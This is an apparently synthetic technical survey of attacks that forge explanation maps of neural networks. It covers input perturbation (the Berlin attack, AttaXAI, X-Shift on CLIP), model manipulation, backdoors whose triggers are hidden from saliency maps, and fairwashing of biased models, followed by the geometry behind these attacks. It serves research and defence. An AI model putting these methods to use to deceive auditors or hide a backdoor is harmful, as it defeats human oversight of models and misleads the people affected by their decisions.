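# Manipulating and Evaluating Explanations of Neural Networks

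## What an explanation map is and what an adversary can change

An explanation map, also called a saliency map or attribution, is a list of scores for how much each feature of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the map is usually shown as a heatmap on top of the picture. For a model that decides on loans, the features are entries such as income and debt.

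People use these maps to check whether a model works for sensible reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

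This kind of inspection works only if nobody has tampered with the map. At TU Berlin, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can forge a map through a hardly visible change to the input. Members of the same group later forged maps by altering the model. Researchers at TU Braunschweig drew up criteria for judging explanation methods in computer security. One of them, Christian Wressnegger, continued this research at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. His group there classified the attacks and, in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026), tested a defence.

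### A linear score and a deep network

A classifier turns an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ into a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. In the simplest case the score is linear:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$$

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, debt and years at the current address, with weights 2, −1.5 and 0.5 and a constant $b=-1$. An applicant with values 3, 2 and 1 scores −1 + 6 − 3 + 0.5 = 2.5. Each feature contributes exactly its weight times its value, which is 6 for income, −3 for debt and 0.5 for the address. These contributions and the constant add up to the score. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* gives this transparency as one of the main reasons linear models are so common in the sciences.

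A deep network has no such simple answer. Each neuron adds up weighted outputs from the layer below and passes the sum through a non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. After a few layers, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. This dependence makes it hard to divide the output among the features, even for a function as simple as the product $f(x)=x_1x_2$. At the point (1, 1), the output is 1, and setting either feature to zero reduces it to 0. Each feature therefore seems responsible for the whole output, but the two contributions would then add up to 2.

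Every explanation method settles this by some convention. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". An auditor therefore has no single true map against which to check a suspicious one.

### White-box methods

White-box explanation methods compute the map from the inside of the network, so whoever runs them needs its weights. Write $f(x)$ for the score of the class in question and $h(x)$ for the map. The plainest method is the **gradient**,

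$$h(x)=\nabla f(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right),$$

which measures how fast the score changes when each feature changes by a tiny amount. For the lender's model it returns the weights (2, −1.5, 0.5), whoever the applicant is. **Gradient × input** multiplies each entry by the feature's value, $h(x)=x\odot\nabla f(x)$, and so recovers the exact contributions (6, −3, 0.5) of the linear case.

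Both methods go wrong where a network's output flattens out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, a function that rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for having lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, picks a baseline input $\bar x$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

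$$h_i(x)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the other half. The average gradient is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores sum to $f(x)-f(\bar x)$, a property called completeness. However, the individual scores depend on the baseline. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute the map (½, ½) with the baseline (0, 0) and the map (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0), although the model and the prediction are the same in both cases.

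**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts from the output and hands the score back through the network, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, built it on a conservation law. The relevance $R$ in every layer must add up to the same total:

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_k R_k^{(l+1)}=\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

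A neuron $k$ passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in. If $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$, its share is

$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_iw_{ik}}{\sum_j a_jw_{jk}},$$

and the relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of the shares it receives from above.

Conservation alone does not determine a unique map, as Bach and colleagues point out. For example, splitting the lender's score of 2.5 in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives about 1.58, 0.79 and 0.13. These values add up correctly but count the applicant's debt in her favour. Users of LRP therefore have to choose a rule. Dombrowski and colleagues start with a relevance of 1 at the winning class and then count only positive weights, except at the pixel layer, where a separate rule allows for the limited range of pixel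 values. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that return identical outputs on every input, whereas gradients cannot.

The Berlin experiments also cover two related methods. **Guided backpropagation** computes a gradient but sets its negative components to zero when backpropagating through the non-linearities. **Pattern Attribution** runs ordinary backpropagation after multiplying the weights by patterns learned beforehand.

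**Grad-CAM**, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for image networks, stops short of the pixels. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each grid, uses that average as the grid's weight, and adds up the weighted grids:

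$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad h=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)$$

The ReLU discards evidence against the class. The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet) and must be enlarged to cover the image.

### Black-box methods

Black-box explanation methods never look inside the model. They send it altered versions of the input and fit a simple model to the answers.

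**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, first cuts the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then switches random selections of these parts off, for instance by greying out patches, and records the model's output each time. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to the answers:

$$\min_g\ \sum_z\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

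Here $z$ is an altered input, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that marks which parts are on. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ moves away from the original $x$, and $\Omega$ keeps the number of parts in the explanation small. The coefficients of $g$ are the map. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that this scheme cannot explain some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches on and off will not reveal that the model relies on the sepia tone.

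**SHAP** comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $M$ features in all, feature $i$ gets the score

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

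This is the average change in the output when feature $i$ becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features could become known. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the meaning of a missing feature is fixed, this is the only additive scheme that satisfies three conditions: the scores sum to the output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of other features.

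The exact sum requires a value for every subset of features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary models, samples subsets and fits a linear regression as LIME does, with weights chosen to make the coefficients Shapley values.

For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score reduces to $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's difference from its average. If the lender's average applicant has the values 3, 1 and 4, the map for our applicant is (0, −1.5, −1.5). Income drops from the largest contribution to zero because this applicant earns exactly the average. So even a linear score has more than one defensible map when contributions are measured relative to a reference applicant.

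### What the adversary controls

Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a systematization from 2024, sort attacks on explanations by what the adversary controls and by what the adversary wants.

In **input manipulation**, the adversary perturbs the input $x$ into $\tilde x$ and leaves the model unchanged. Anyone who can submit an image or a file to someone else's system can attempt this. The change must usually be too small to notice, $\|\tilde x-x\|\le\epsilon$. Some attackers control only a patch of the image, and some look for a single perturbation that works on many inputs.

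**Model manipulation** changes the network's weights or replaces the network, but leaves the inputs unchanged. A firm that trains models for others can do this, but the altered model must pass the customer's tests before it is used. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish two standards. The looser one allows accuracy on test data to fall by at most $\epsilon$. The stricter one requires the altered model to give the same answer as the original on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, even where the original is wrong. They consider it an open question how much an attacker could achieve indirectly, by adding bad examples to the training data. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, already list such data poisoning among the most common attacks.

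In **system manipulation**, the adversary controls the whole pipeline, so predictions and explanations need not come from the same model. A company could make decisions with a biased model and display explanations from a fair one. The adversary needs no special technique to preserve the predictions, because the original model still makes them.

An adversary can also change both the model and the input. In a backdoor attack, the adversary trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and later adds the trigger to chosen inputs.

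Of the 31 works in Noppel and Wressnegger's table of attacks, 26 attack white-box methods and ten attack black-box methods; five attack both. Fairwashing, which means making an unfair model appear fair, is the exception, as four of its five works deal with black-box methods.

### What the adversary wants

An attack can change only the prediction, only the explanation, or both.

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation | Who would want it |
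|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | preserve | alter | A lender whose model uses gender and who wants the auditor to see only income and debt |
| Explanation-preserving | alter | preserve | A malware author who wants a file to pass as harmless and its explanation to look normal |
| Dual | alter | alter | An intruder who forces a wrong decision and draws the analyst's eye to an irrelevant spot |

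Ordinary adversarial examples, which change a prediction without regard to the explanation, fall outside this scheme. An analyst can often detect them from the explanation map, as with ordinary backdoors, because the map tends to highlight exactly where the trigger is. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), from the Karlsruhe group, describes two attacks that avoid this. In the "red-herring" attack, the trigger changes the prediction and moves the highlighted region to harmless features, which makes it a dual attack. In the "full-disguise" attack, the trigger still changes the prediction, in one demonstration to "automobile", but the map looks as it would without the trigger. This explanation-preserving attack is arguably harder for an analyst to detect, since the map is a valid explanation of the clean picture.

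The names for these attacks vary across the field. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) uses "dual-target" for an attack that forces a chosen prediction while keeping the explanation close to the original. In the Karlsruhe terminology, this is an explanation-preserving attack, not a dual one.

Attacks that alter the explanation differ in how precisely the adversary specifies the new map. A **targeted** attack minimises the distance $d(h(\tilde x),h^t)$ to a particular target map $h^t$. An **untargeted** attack tries to move the map as far as possible from the original, and any sufficiently different result counts as success, for example one in which none of the ten most important features keeps its rank. Noppel and Wressnegger add a **semi-targeted** kind, where the target depends on the input, as when the adversary wants every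 map inverted. Not every target is attainable. An all-zero map may be impossible to produce, so experimenters often use the genuine map of another image as the target, which guarantees that it is at least plausible.

### When two maps count as close

To say that an attack reached its target, one needs a measure of how alike two maps are. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the Berlin group's follow-up paper, defines the three in common use. For maps $u$ and $v$ with $n$ entries each, the **mean squared error** is

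$$\mathrm{MSE}(u,v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(u_i-v_i)^2$$

It is zero for identical maps and grows with every difference, including a mere difference in scale. The **Pearson correlation coefficient** ignores scale. It subtracts each map's mean, $\mu_u$ or $\mu_v$, and asks whether the two maps rise and fall at the same pixels:

$$\mathrm{PCC}(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i(u_i-\mu_u)(v_i-\mu_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(u_i-\mu_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(v_i-\mu_v)^2}}$$

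Neither formula takes account of where the pixels lie, so shuffling both maps in the same way would change nothing. The **structural similarity index** does consider the neighbourhood. It compares means, variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{uv}$ inside a 7 by 7 window around each pixel, and then averages over all windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v)=\frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v+c_1)(2\sigma_{uv}+c_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+c_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+c_2)}$$

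The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the range of the map's values and keep the division stable. A correlation or structural similarity of 1 means a perfect match.

The similarity measures can disagree badly. Dombrowski and colleagues scale every map so that its entries sum to one, which makes each pixel's value very small. Suppose one map of a 224 by 224 pixel image spreads its weight evenly over the left half and another spreads it evenly over the right half. Their mean squared error is about 0.0000000016, which would suggest that the maps are nearly identical, but their correlation is −1, the lowest possible value.

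An attack by gradual optimisation rarely reaches its target exactly, so researchers have to decide how close is close enough. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) sets an explicit threshold $\tau$. A targeted attack succeeds if the distance between the forged map and the target is at most $\tau$, and an untargeted attack succeeds if the distance between the forged map and the original is at least $\tau$. Depending on the choice of $\tau$, almost all targeted attacks succeed or almost none do, so success rates from papers with different thresholds or measures are not comparable. Dombrowski and colleagues set no threshold in their main experiment. They report the spread of all three measures over 100 images for each explanation method, and they also inspected the maps by eye to confirm that the forgeries look like their targets.

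## Changing the explanation by changing the input

In 2017, two groups showed that a change too slight to affect a prediction can still upset its explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for the perturbation $\delta$ that moves the explanation map as far as possible from the original:

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

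The predicted class must also stay the same. Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel, and $D$ measures how far apart the two maps are. In one version of the attack, $D$ grows as the scores of the most important pixels fall. In another, it grows as the map's centre of mass moves across the image. The algorithm takes 300 small steps, changing every pixel in the direction that increases $D$. It then returns the image with the largest $D$ among those that the network still classifies as before.

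Ghorbani and colleagues attacked 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They used three explanation methods: the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's output with its output on a reference input. The attacks disturbed the maps far more than random noise did, but noise alone had a large effect. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000, though the maps kept their overall shape. A low overlap of top pixels therefore does not prove that anyone has redirected the explanation.

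Dombrowski and colleagues later described this work as untargeted. That fits the two versions above, but a third version raises the scores inside a region the attacker picks. In a photograph of a trailer truck, this version moved the focus of the maps to a cloud above the truck, while the network still recognised the truck.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this to the network rather than to the explanation methods. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, both before and after the attack. They consider the network fragile because its sensitivity differs so much between two nearly identical pictures. This distinction is of little help to a doctor who uses the map to choose a biopsy site.

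Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the network to compensate. A neuron in the first layer computes $w^\top x+b$ before its non-linearity. If the input becomes $x+m$ and the bias becomes $b-w^\top m$, then

$$w^\top(x+m)+\big(b-w^\top m\big)=w^\top x+b,$$

so everything above the first layer stays as it was. Suppose the lender from the previous section starts to record income as the difference from 3. The applicant's income drops from 3 to 0, the constant rises from −1 to 5, and her score is still 2.5. Gradient × input used to credit her income with 6 points and now credits it with none.

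Kindermans and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. The maps from gradient × input, from LRP and from Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline changed. Integrated Gradients with a black image as baseline withstood this shift, because the baseline moved along with the data, but it failed when the added constant was a checkerboard pattern. To show how much control an attacker has, they then drew a cat by hand and solved for the shift that would make gradient × input display it:

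$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\nabla f(x)}-x,$$

where $\hat s$ is the desired map and the division is entry by entry. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed readable, and a cat duly appeared in the explanation of a digit. Of the methods they exposed to the checkerboard and the cat, only Pattern Attribution, which relies on the covariance of the data, withstood both. The gradient and guided backpropagation were not among them, but no constant shift can alter their maps, because the network's weights stay the same.

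This attack has a practical weakness, since the attacker must also reset the network's biases. Normalising the data beforehand would also undo the attack. Maximilian Alber co-authored the papers on both this attack and the Berlin attack, which does not change the network.

### The Berlin attack

Dombrowski and colleagues start from an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$. Write $F(x)$ for the network's outputs for all classes together. The manipulated image $\tilde x$ has to meet three conditions:

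1. The outputs stay approximately the same, $F(\tilde x)\approx F(x)$.
2. The explanation is close to the target, $h(\tilde x)\approx h^t$.
3. The perturbation $\|\tilde x-x\|$ is too small to notice.

The condition on the outputs is stricter than the one Ghorbani and colleagues imposed, which applied only to the predicted class. Here the probabilities of all the other classes must also stay the same, so a user who watches the model's confidence would see nothing unusual.

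To find such an image, they minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal L(\tilde x)=\|h(\tilde x)-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|F(\tilde x)-F(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs close to their original values. The weight $\gamma$ must be large enough to stop the prediction from drifting but small enough to let the map change. The search uses gradient descent to adjust the pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. After each step, it resets any pixel value outside the valid range. The loss has no term for the size of the perturbation, so Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards how similar the final images were to the originals.

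With a ReLU network, this search gets stuck immediately. Gradient descent uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, which depends on the derivative of the map $h$. For the gradient method, $h$ is already a first derivative, so its derivative is a second derivative. The ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink between them. The gradient map of a ReLU network is therefore constant within small regions of input space and jumps at their borders. Inside a region, the computed gradient of the map term is zero, so it gives no direction for changing the input.

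Dombrowski and colleagues therefore run the search on a copy of the network in which softplus replaces the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

This function follows the ReLU closely but rounds off the kink. At $z=0$, where the ReLU returns 0, softplus returns about 0.069 for $\beta=10$ and about 0.007 for $\beta=100$. Its second derivative there is $\beta/4$, so the search has a gradient to follow. In most runs they raised $\beta$ gradually from 10 to 100, which gave slightly better results. The gradual increase did not speed up the search for LRP, whose rules do not involve the second derivative. After the search, they feed the finished image to the original ReLU network and count only the result on that network. Ghorbani and colleagues had already used the same substitution in their attack.

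The main experiment tested VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six explanation methods (gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and Pattern Attribution), using 100 randomly chosen images for each. They paired each image with a second random image, whose explanation map served as the target. They describe the attack as taking a few thousand steps of gradient descent, but the settings they list are 1,500 steps for most methods and 500 for Integrated Gradients.

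The forged maps closely resembled their targets by all three similarity measures, and the manipulated images closely resembled the originals. The network gave every manipulated image the same class as its original. The median change in its output, $\|F(\tilde x)-F(x)\|$, was on the order of 0.001. In one example, all six methods give a manipulated photograph of a dog the explanation of a photograph of a cat.

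Dombrowski and colleagues ran narrower tests beyond VGG-16. The attack worked about equally well on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, but they tested only the gradient method on these networks and used up to 4,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, they attacked only LRP. DenseNet-121 needed larger values of $\beta$, from 30 to 300, because its softplus copy otherwise gave maps unlike those of the real network. The attack evidently depends on a smooth copy whose maps resemble the original network's. They attribute the attack's success to the strong curvature of surfaces of constant network output and propose smoothing the explanation as a remedy.

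Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that an attacker can change a map "arbitrarily". In their main experiment, they drew the attacked image and the target at random, so the two were unrelated, but every target was a genuine map of some photograph. Their best-known example goes further, with a target that spells out the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". However, they add up the absolute values of the colour channels to get one score per pixel, so a successful forgery controls where the importance lies but not whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

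### A normal map for a wrong prediction

An attacker who wants a wrong decision has to hide it, and ordinary adversarial examples often have conspicuous maps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built an attack that removes this clue. It forces a chosen wrong class $c$ while it keeps the map close to $h^t$, which here is the map of the untouched image:

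$$\min_{\tilde x}\ -\log F_c(\tilde x)+\lambda\,\|h(\tilde x)-h^t\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde x-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The loss closely resembles the Berlin one, except that its prediction term pushes the output towards a new class. Zhang and colleagues also had to smooth the ReLU to attack the gradient method. They found it more efficient to run several hundred steps of an ordinary adversarial attack before adding the map term.

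They tested the attack on two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each. The four explanation methods were deliberately different in kind:

- the gradient;
- CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM;
- MASK, which looks for the smallest part of the image whose replacement by noise lowers the score;
- RTS, a separate network trained to predict maps directly.

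Between 96% and 100% of the attacks made the classifier predict the chosen class, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. These success rates measure only the prediction. To compare the original and new maps, Zhang and colleagues divided the area both maps highlight by the area at least one highlights. This overlap averaged more than 0.5, the usual threshold for a match in object detection, for every method and more than 0.9 for RTS. They repeated the test on a competition-winning classifier for skin lesions, where the overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four methods.

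The gradient method held out best, and Zhang and colleagues offer a reason based on Integrated Gradients. Take the original image as the baseline. Let $u=\tilde x-x$ be the perturbation, and let $v$ be the average gradient along the line from $x$ to $\tilde x$. By completeness, the change in the output equals the sum of the scores $u_iv_i$, and

$$\sum_i u_iv_i\ \le\ \sum_i|u_iv_i|$$

The right-hand side is their measure of how much the map has changed, so the total change in the map must be at least as large as the jump in the prediction. They acknowledge that this does not rule out the attack. Even if the probability jumps from 0 to 1, the required change is only about 0.00002 per pixel when spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image.

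Zhang and colleagues also tested how freely an attacker can choose the map while changing the prediction, and found that this depends considerably on the explanation method. Their targets were rectangles and circles at random positions, which look nothing like the explanation of a photograph. For CAM, the average distance per pixel from the forged map was 0.04 to the target and 0.50 to the original map. For the gradient, the two distances were 0.10 and 0.16, so those maps had moved only part of the way to the target.

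An image manipulated to fool one explanation method rarely fools another. Images that Zhang and colleagues had prepared against MASK gave CAM maps further from the originals than those of ordinary adversarial examples, at 0.34 against 0.22. An analyst could therefore check for manipulation by comparing several kinds of explanation. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who expects this can include all of them in the loss. Theory offers less protection against these attacks than against the Berlin attack because, according to *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), theoretical work on robust attribution is largely restricted to attacks that leave the prediction unchanged.

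### Attacks without access to the weights

The Berlin attack differentiates the explanation map with respect to the pixels, so the attacker needs the network's architecture and weights. An attacker can realistically get these for a public model, but not for one behind a web interface. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a substitute network on the real network's outputs, but they leave this for later work.

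*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, 2022) presents AttaXAI, an attack that does not need the network's weights. It uses only the network's raw outputs and the explanation map for each image it submits. It replaces gradient descent with an evolutionary search, which explores the space of images by continually updating a Gaussian probability distribution (*A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning*, 2023). In tests with pretrained VGG-16, MobileNet and Inception-v3 networks, it steered several explanation methods towards a specific target map.

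Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, present their own black-box attack as a break with earlier methods, all of which they describe as dependent on access to the weights or on many steps. AttaXAI shows that access to the weights was already unnecessary. What is new is the speed, because the attack alters the image in a single step:

1. The attacker submits the original image and notes the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. For a picture of a dog, this might be "cat".
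2. From a collection of cat pictures, the attacker takes the one that the model classifies as a cat with the greatest confidence, and requests its explanation.
3. The attacker selects a share $k$ of the features with the highest positive scores in that explanation and blends them into the dog picture at the same positions, as $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the cat picture and $\alpha$ lies between 0.03 and 0.15.

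Pesce and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B16, and compared it with Gaussian noise. They measured the total absolute change in the map as a percentage of the original map, which can exceed 100%. The table gives their results at $\alpha=0.06$ for DeepLIFT SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values with DeepLIFT.

| Network | Share $k$ of features | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack |
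|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 17.8% | 21.8% | 0.75% |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 3.18% |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 87.7% | 72.1% | 5.63% |
| ViT-B16 | 1% | 45.4% | 21.6% | 0.76% |
| ViT-B16 | 20% | 129.3% | 68.7% | 3.27% |
| ViT-B16 | 80% | 156.9% | 89.4% | 5.05% |

Pesce and colleagues write that the attack significantly outperforms the baseline. This holds for the transformer, but on ResNet-18 noise alone achieves most of the effect, and with few features it disturbs the map more than the attack does. The attack also changes the model's confidence more than noise does (3.18% against 1.30% for ResNet-18 at 20% of the features). An attacker cannot choose the new map, so although the method is an easy way to spoil an explanation, AttaXAI is better evidence that an outsider can forge one.

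Both attacks still require a system that returns an explanation for any image submitted, so neither works against a service that returns only its decisions.

### Vision-language models

Unlike the networks discussed so far, which choose from a fixed list of classes, vision-language models such as CLIP match pictures with texts. CLIP turns the picture into one summary vector and each candidate text into another, and predicts the text whose vector is most similar to the picture's. To explain a prediction, users can compare the text's vector with a separate vector for each patch of the picture, which gives a coarse heatmap. Because the prediction uses the summary vector and the heatmap uses the patch vectors, an attacker can try to change the patch vectors while keeping the summary vector the same.

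*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) does this with an attack called X-Shift. Its loss rewards high similarity between a few patches and a text the attacker chooses, such as "ground", and low similarity for the remaining patches. Another term keeps the predicted label, for instance "bench", unchanged. Two further terms make the chosen text dominate within each patch and concentrate the heatmap. The attack alters only a limited number of pixels. It uses gradients computed through the network, so it belongs with the white-box attacks above, although Babadi and Karimipour call the setting "grey-box" and write that the attack needs no access to the model's parameters. Needing these gradients is a small obstacle for CLIP, since its weights are public.

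They tested three versions of CLIP on three image collections and measured the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, where 1 means no change:

| Image collection | Overlap of top patches | Share of top patches that stayed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

The last column is calculated from the overlap, which is the number of patches common to both maps divided by the number that appear in either. Even on ImageNet, well over half of the top patches stayed the same. The average effect is therefore milder than in the example pictures, where the heatmap moves from the object to the background.

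The evidence that predictions stay the same is also weaker than it first appears. No probability changed by more than 0.004 on average, but a change of that size can be enough to change the predicted label. In a comparison on two MS-COCO examples, standard adversarial attacks changed the label while moving the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. X-Shift preserved the label in both examples and changed each pixel by at most 4/255, compared with 128/255 for the standard attacks.

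Babadi and Karimipour's results also cast doubt on their conclusion that the explanation term drives the shift. When they removed parts of the loss, the overlap was lowest, at 0.72, for the variant without that term, compared with 0.79 for the full loss and 0.82 for the explanation term alone. A lower overlap means a larger shift, so the shift was largest without the explanation term.

Perturbations carried over only partly from one version of CLIP to another. Those made on ViT-B/32 left overlaps of 0.59 and 0.63 on the two other versions, and those made on the larger ViT-L/14 left overlaps of 0.78 and 0.86. X-Shift shows that manipulating the input can change the heatmaps of vision-language models, but it does not show that an attacker can control them as closely as Dombrowski and colleagues controlled the maps of VGG-16.

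### Who gains when the prediction stays the same

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes possible motives for changing a model's explanation without changing its decision. A rejected loan applicant who receives a false reason will try to fix the wrong problem. A correct diagnosis with a false explanation may lead to the wrong treatment. An attacker could also discredit a lender by making its model appear to reject people because of their race or religion, or protect a biased model by making it appear fair.

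Some of these motives fit input manipulation better than others. A lender with a biased model controls the model, so it has no need to tamper with each application. The applicant controls the input but gains nothing from a false explanation of her rejection. The most likely attacker is a third party with access to the data before it reaches the model, such as someone who can alter scans before a hospital's system processes them or who supplies the test cases for an audit. The data must also allow small changes. Pixels can be changed slightly, but features that are either present or absent, as in program code, are harder to change unnoticed.

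Whether an attack succeeds also depends on who reads the map. Vadillo and colleagues argue that a user without expertise will accept almost any explanation, while an expert will notice one that makes no sense. To deceive an expert, the attacker needs an ambiguous case, such as a picture of two objects where the map can plausibly highlight the less important one. A map that highlights a plausible but wrong part of a scan is more dangerous than one that spells out a sentence, which would alarm even a novice. An attack that leaves the prediction unchanged achieves nothing where nobody examines individual explanations, as in a self-driving car that must react at once.

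## Why a small change can turn the explanation around

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute their attack's success to how sharply the surfaces of equal output bend. Their theory covers the gradient method and uses only the score $f(x)$ of the predicted class, because the gradient map doesn't depend on any other output.

### Surfaces of equal output

All inputs with the same score as a given input $p$ form the set

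$$S=\{x : f(x)=f(p)\}$$

With two features, the set of inputs that share the same score is a curve, like a contour line on a map. With $d$ features, it is a surface of $d-1$ dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker has 150,527 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the score practically unchanged.

The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. To see why, take any path $\gamma(t)$ that stays on $S$. The score is constant along the path, so its derivative is zero, and the chain rule gives

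$$0=\frac{d}{dt}f(\gamma(t))=\nabla f(\gamma(t))\cdot\dot\gamma(t)$$

The gradient is therefore at right angles to every direction in which one can move along the surface. Its length does not affect the relative importance of the pixels, so Dombrowski and colleagues divide it out and study the unit normal

$$n(x)=\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

How much the explanation changes depends on how fast this normal turns along $S$. On a flat surface it never turns, which is why the lender's linear model has the same gradient for every applicant. On a sphere of radius $r$, moving a distance $s$ along a great circle turns the normal by an angle of $s/r$. The rate of turning, $1/r$, is the curvature.

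Most surfaces bend more in some directions than in others. A cylinder, for example, bends around its axis but not along it. The **Weingarten map** describes all directions at once. It takes a direction $u$ along the surface and returns the rate at which the normal changes in that direction:

$$L_p(u)=-D_u\,n(p)$$

Here $D_u$ is the derivative in the direction $u$, and the minus sign is a convention. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_{d-1}$ of this map are the **principal curvatures**. A small step in the $i$-th principal direction turns the normal by $|\lambda_i|$ radians per unit of distance.

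These curvatures come from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. For two directions $u$ and $v$ along the surface,

$$\langle v, D_u\,n\rangle=\frac{v^\top H\,u}{\|\nabla f\|}$$

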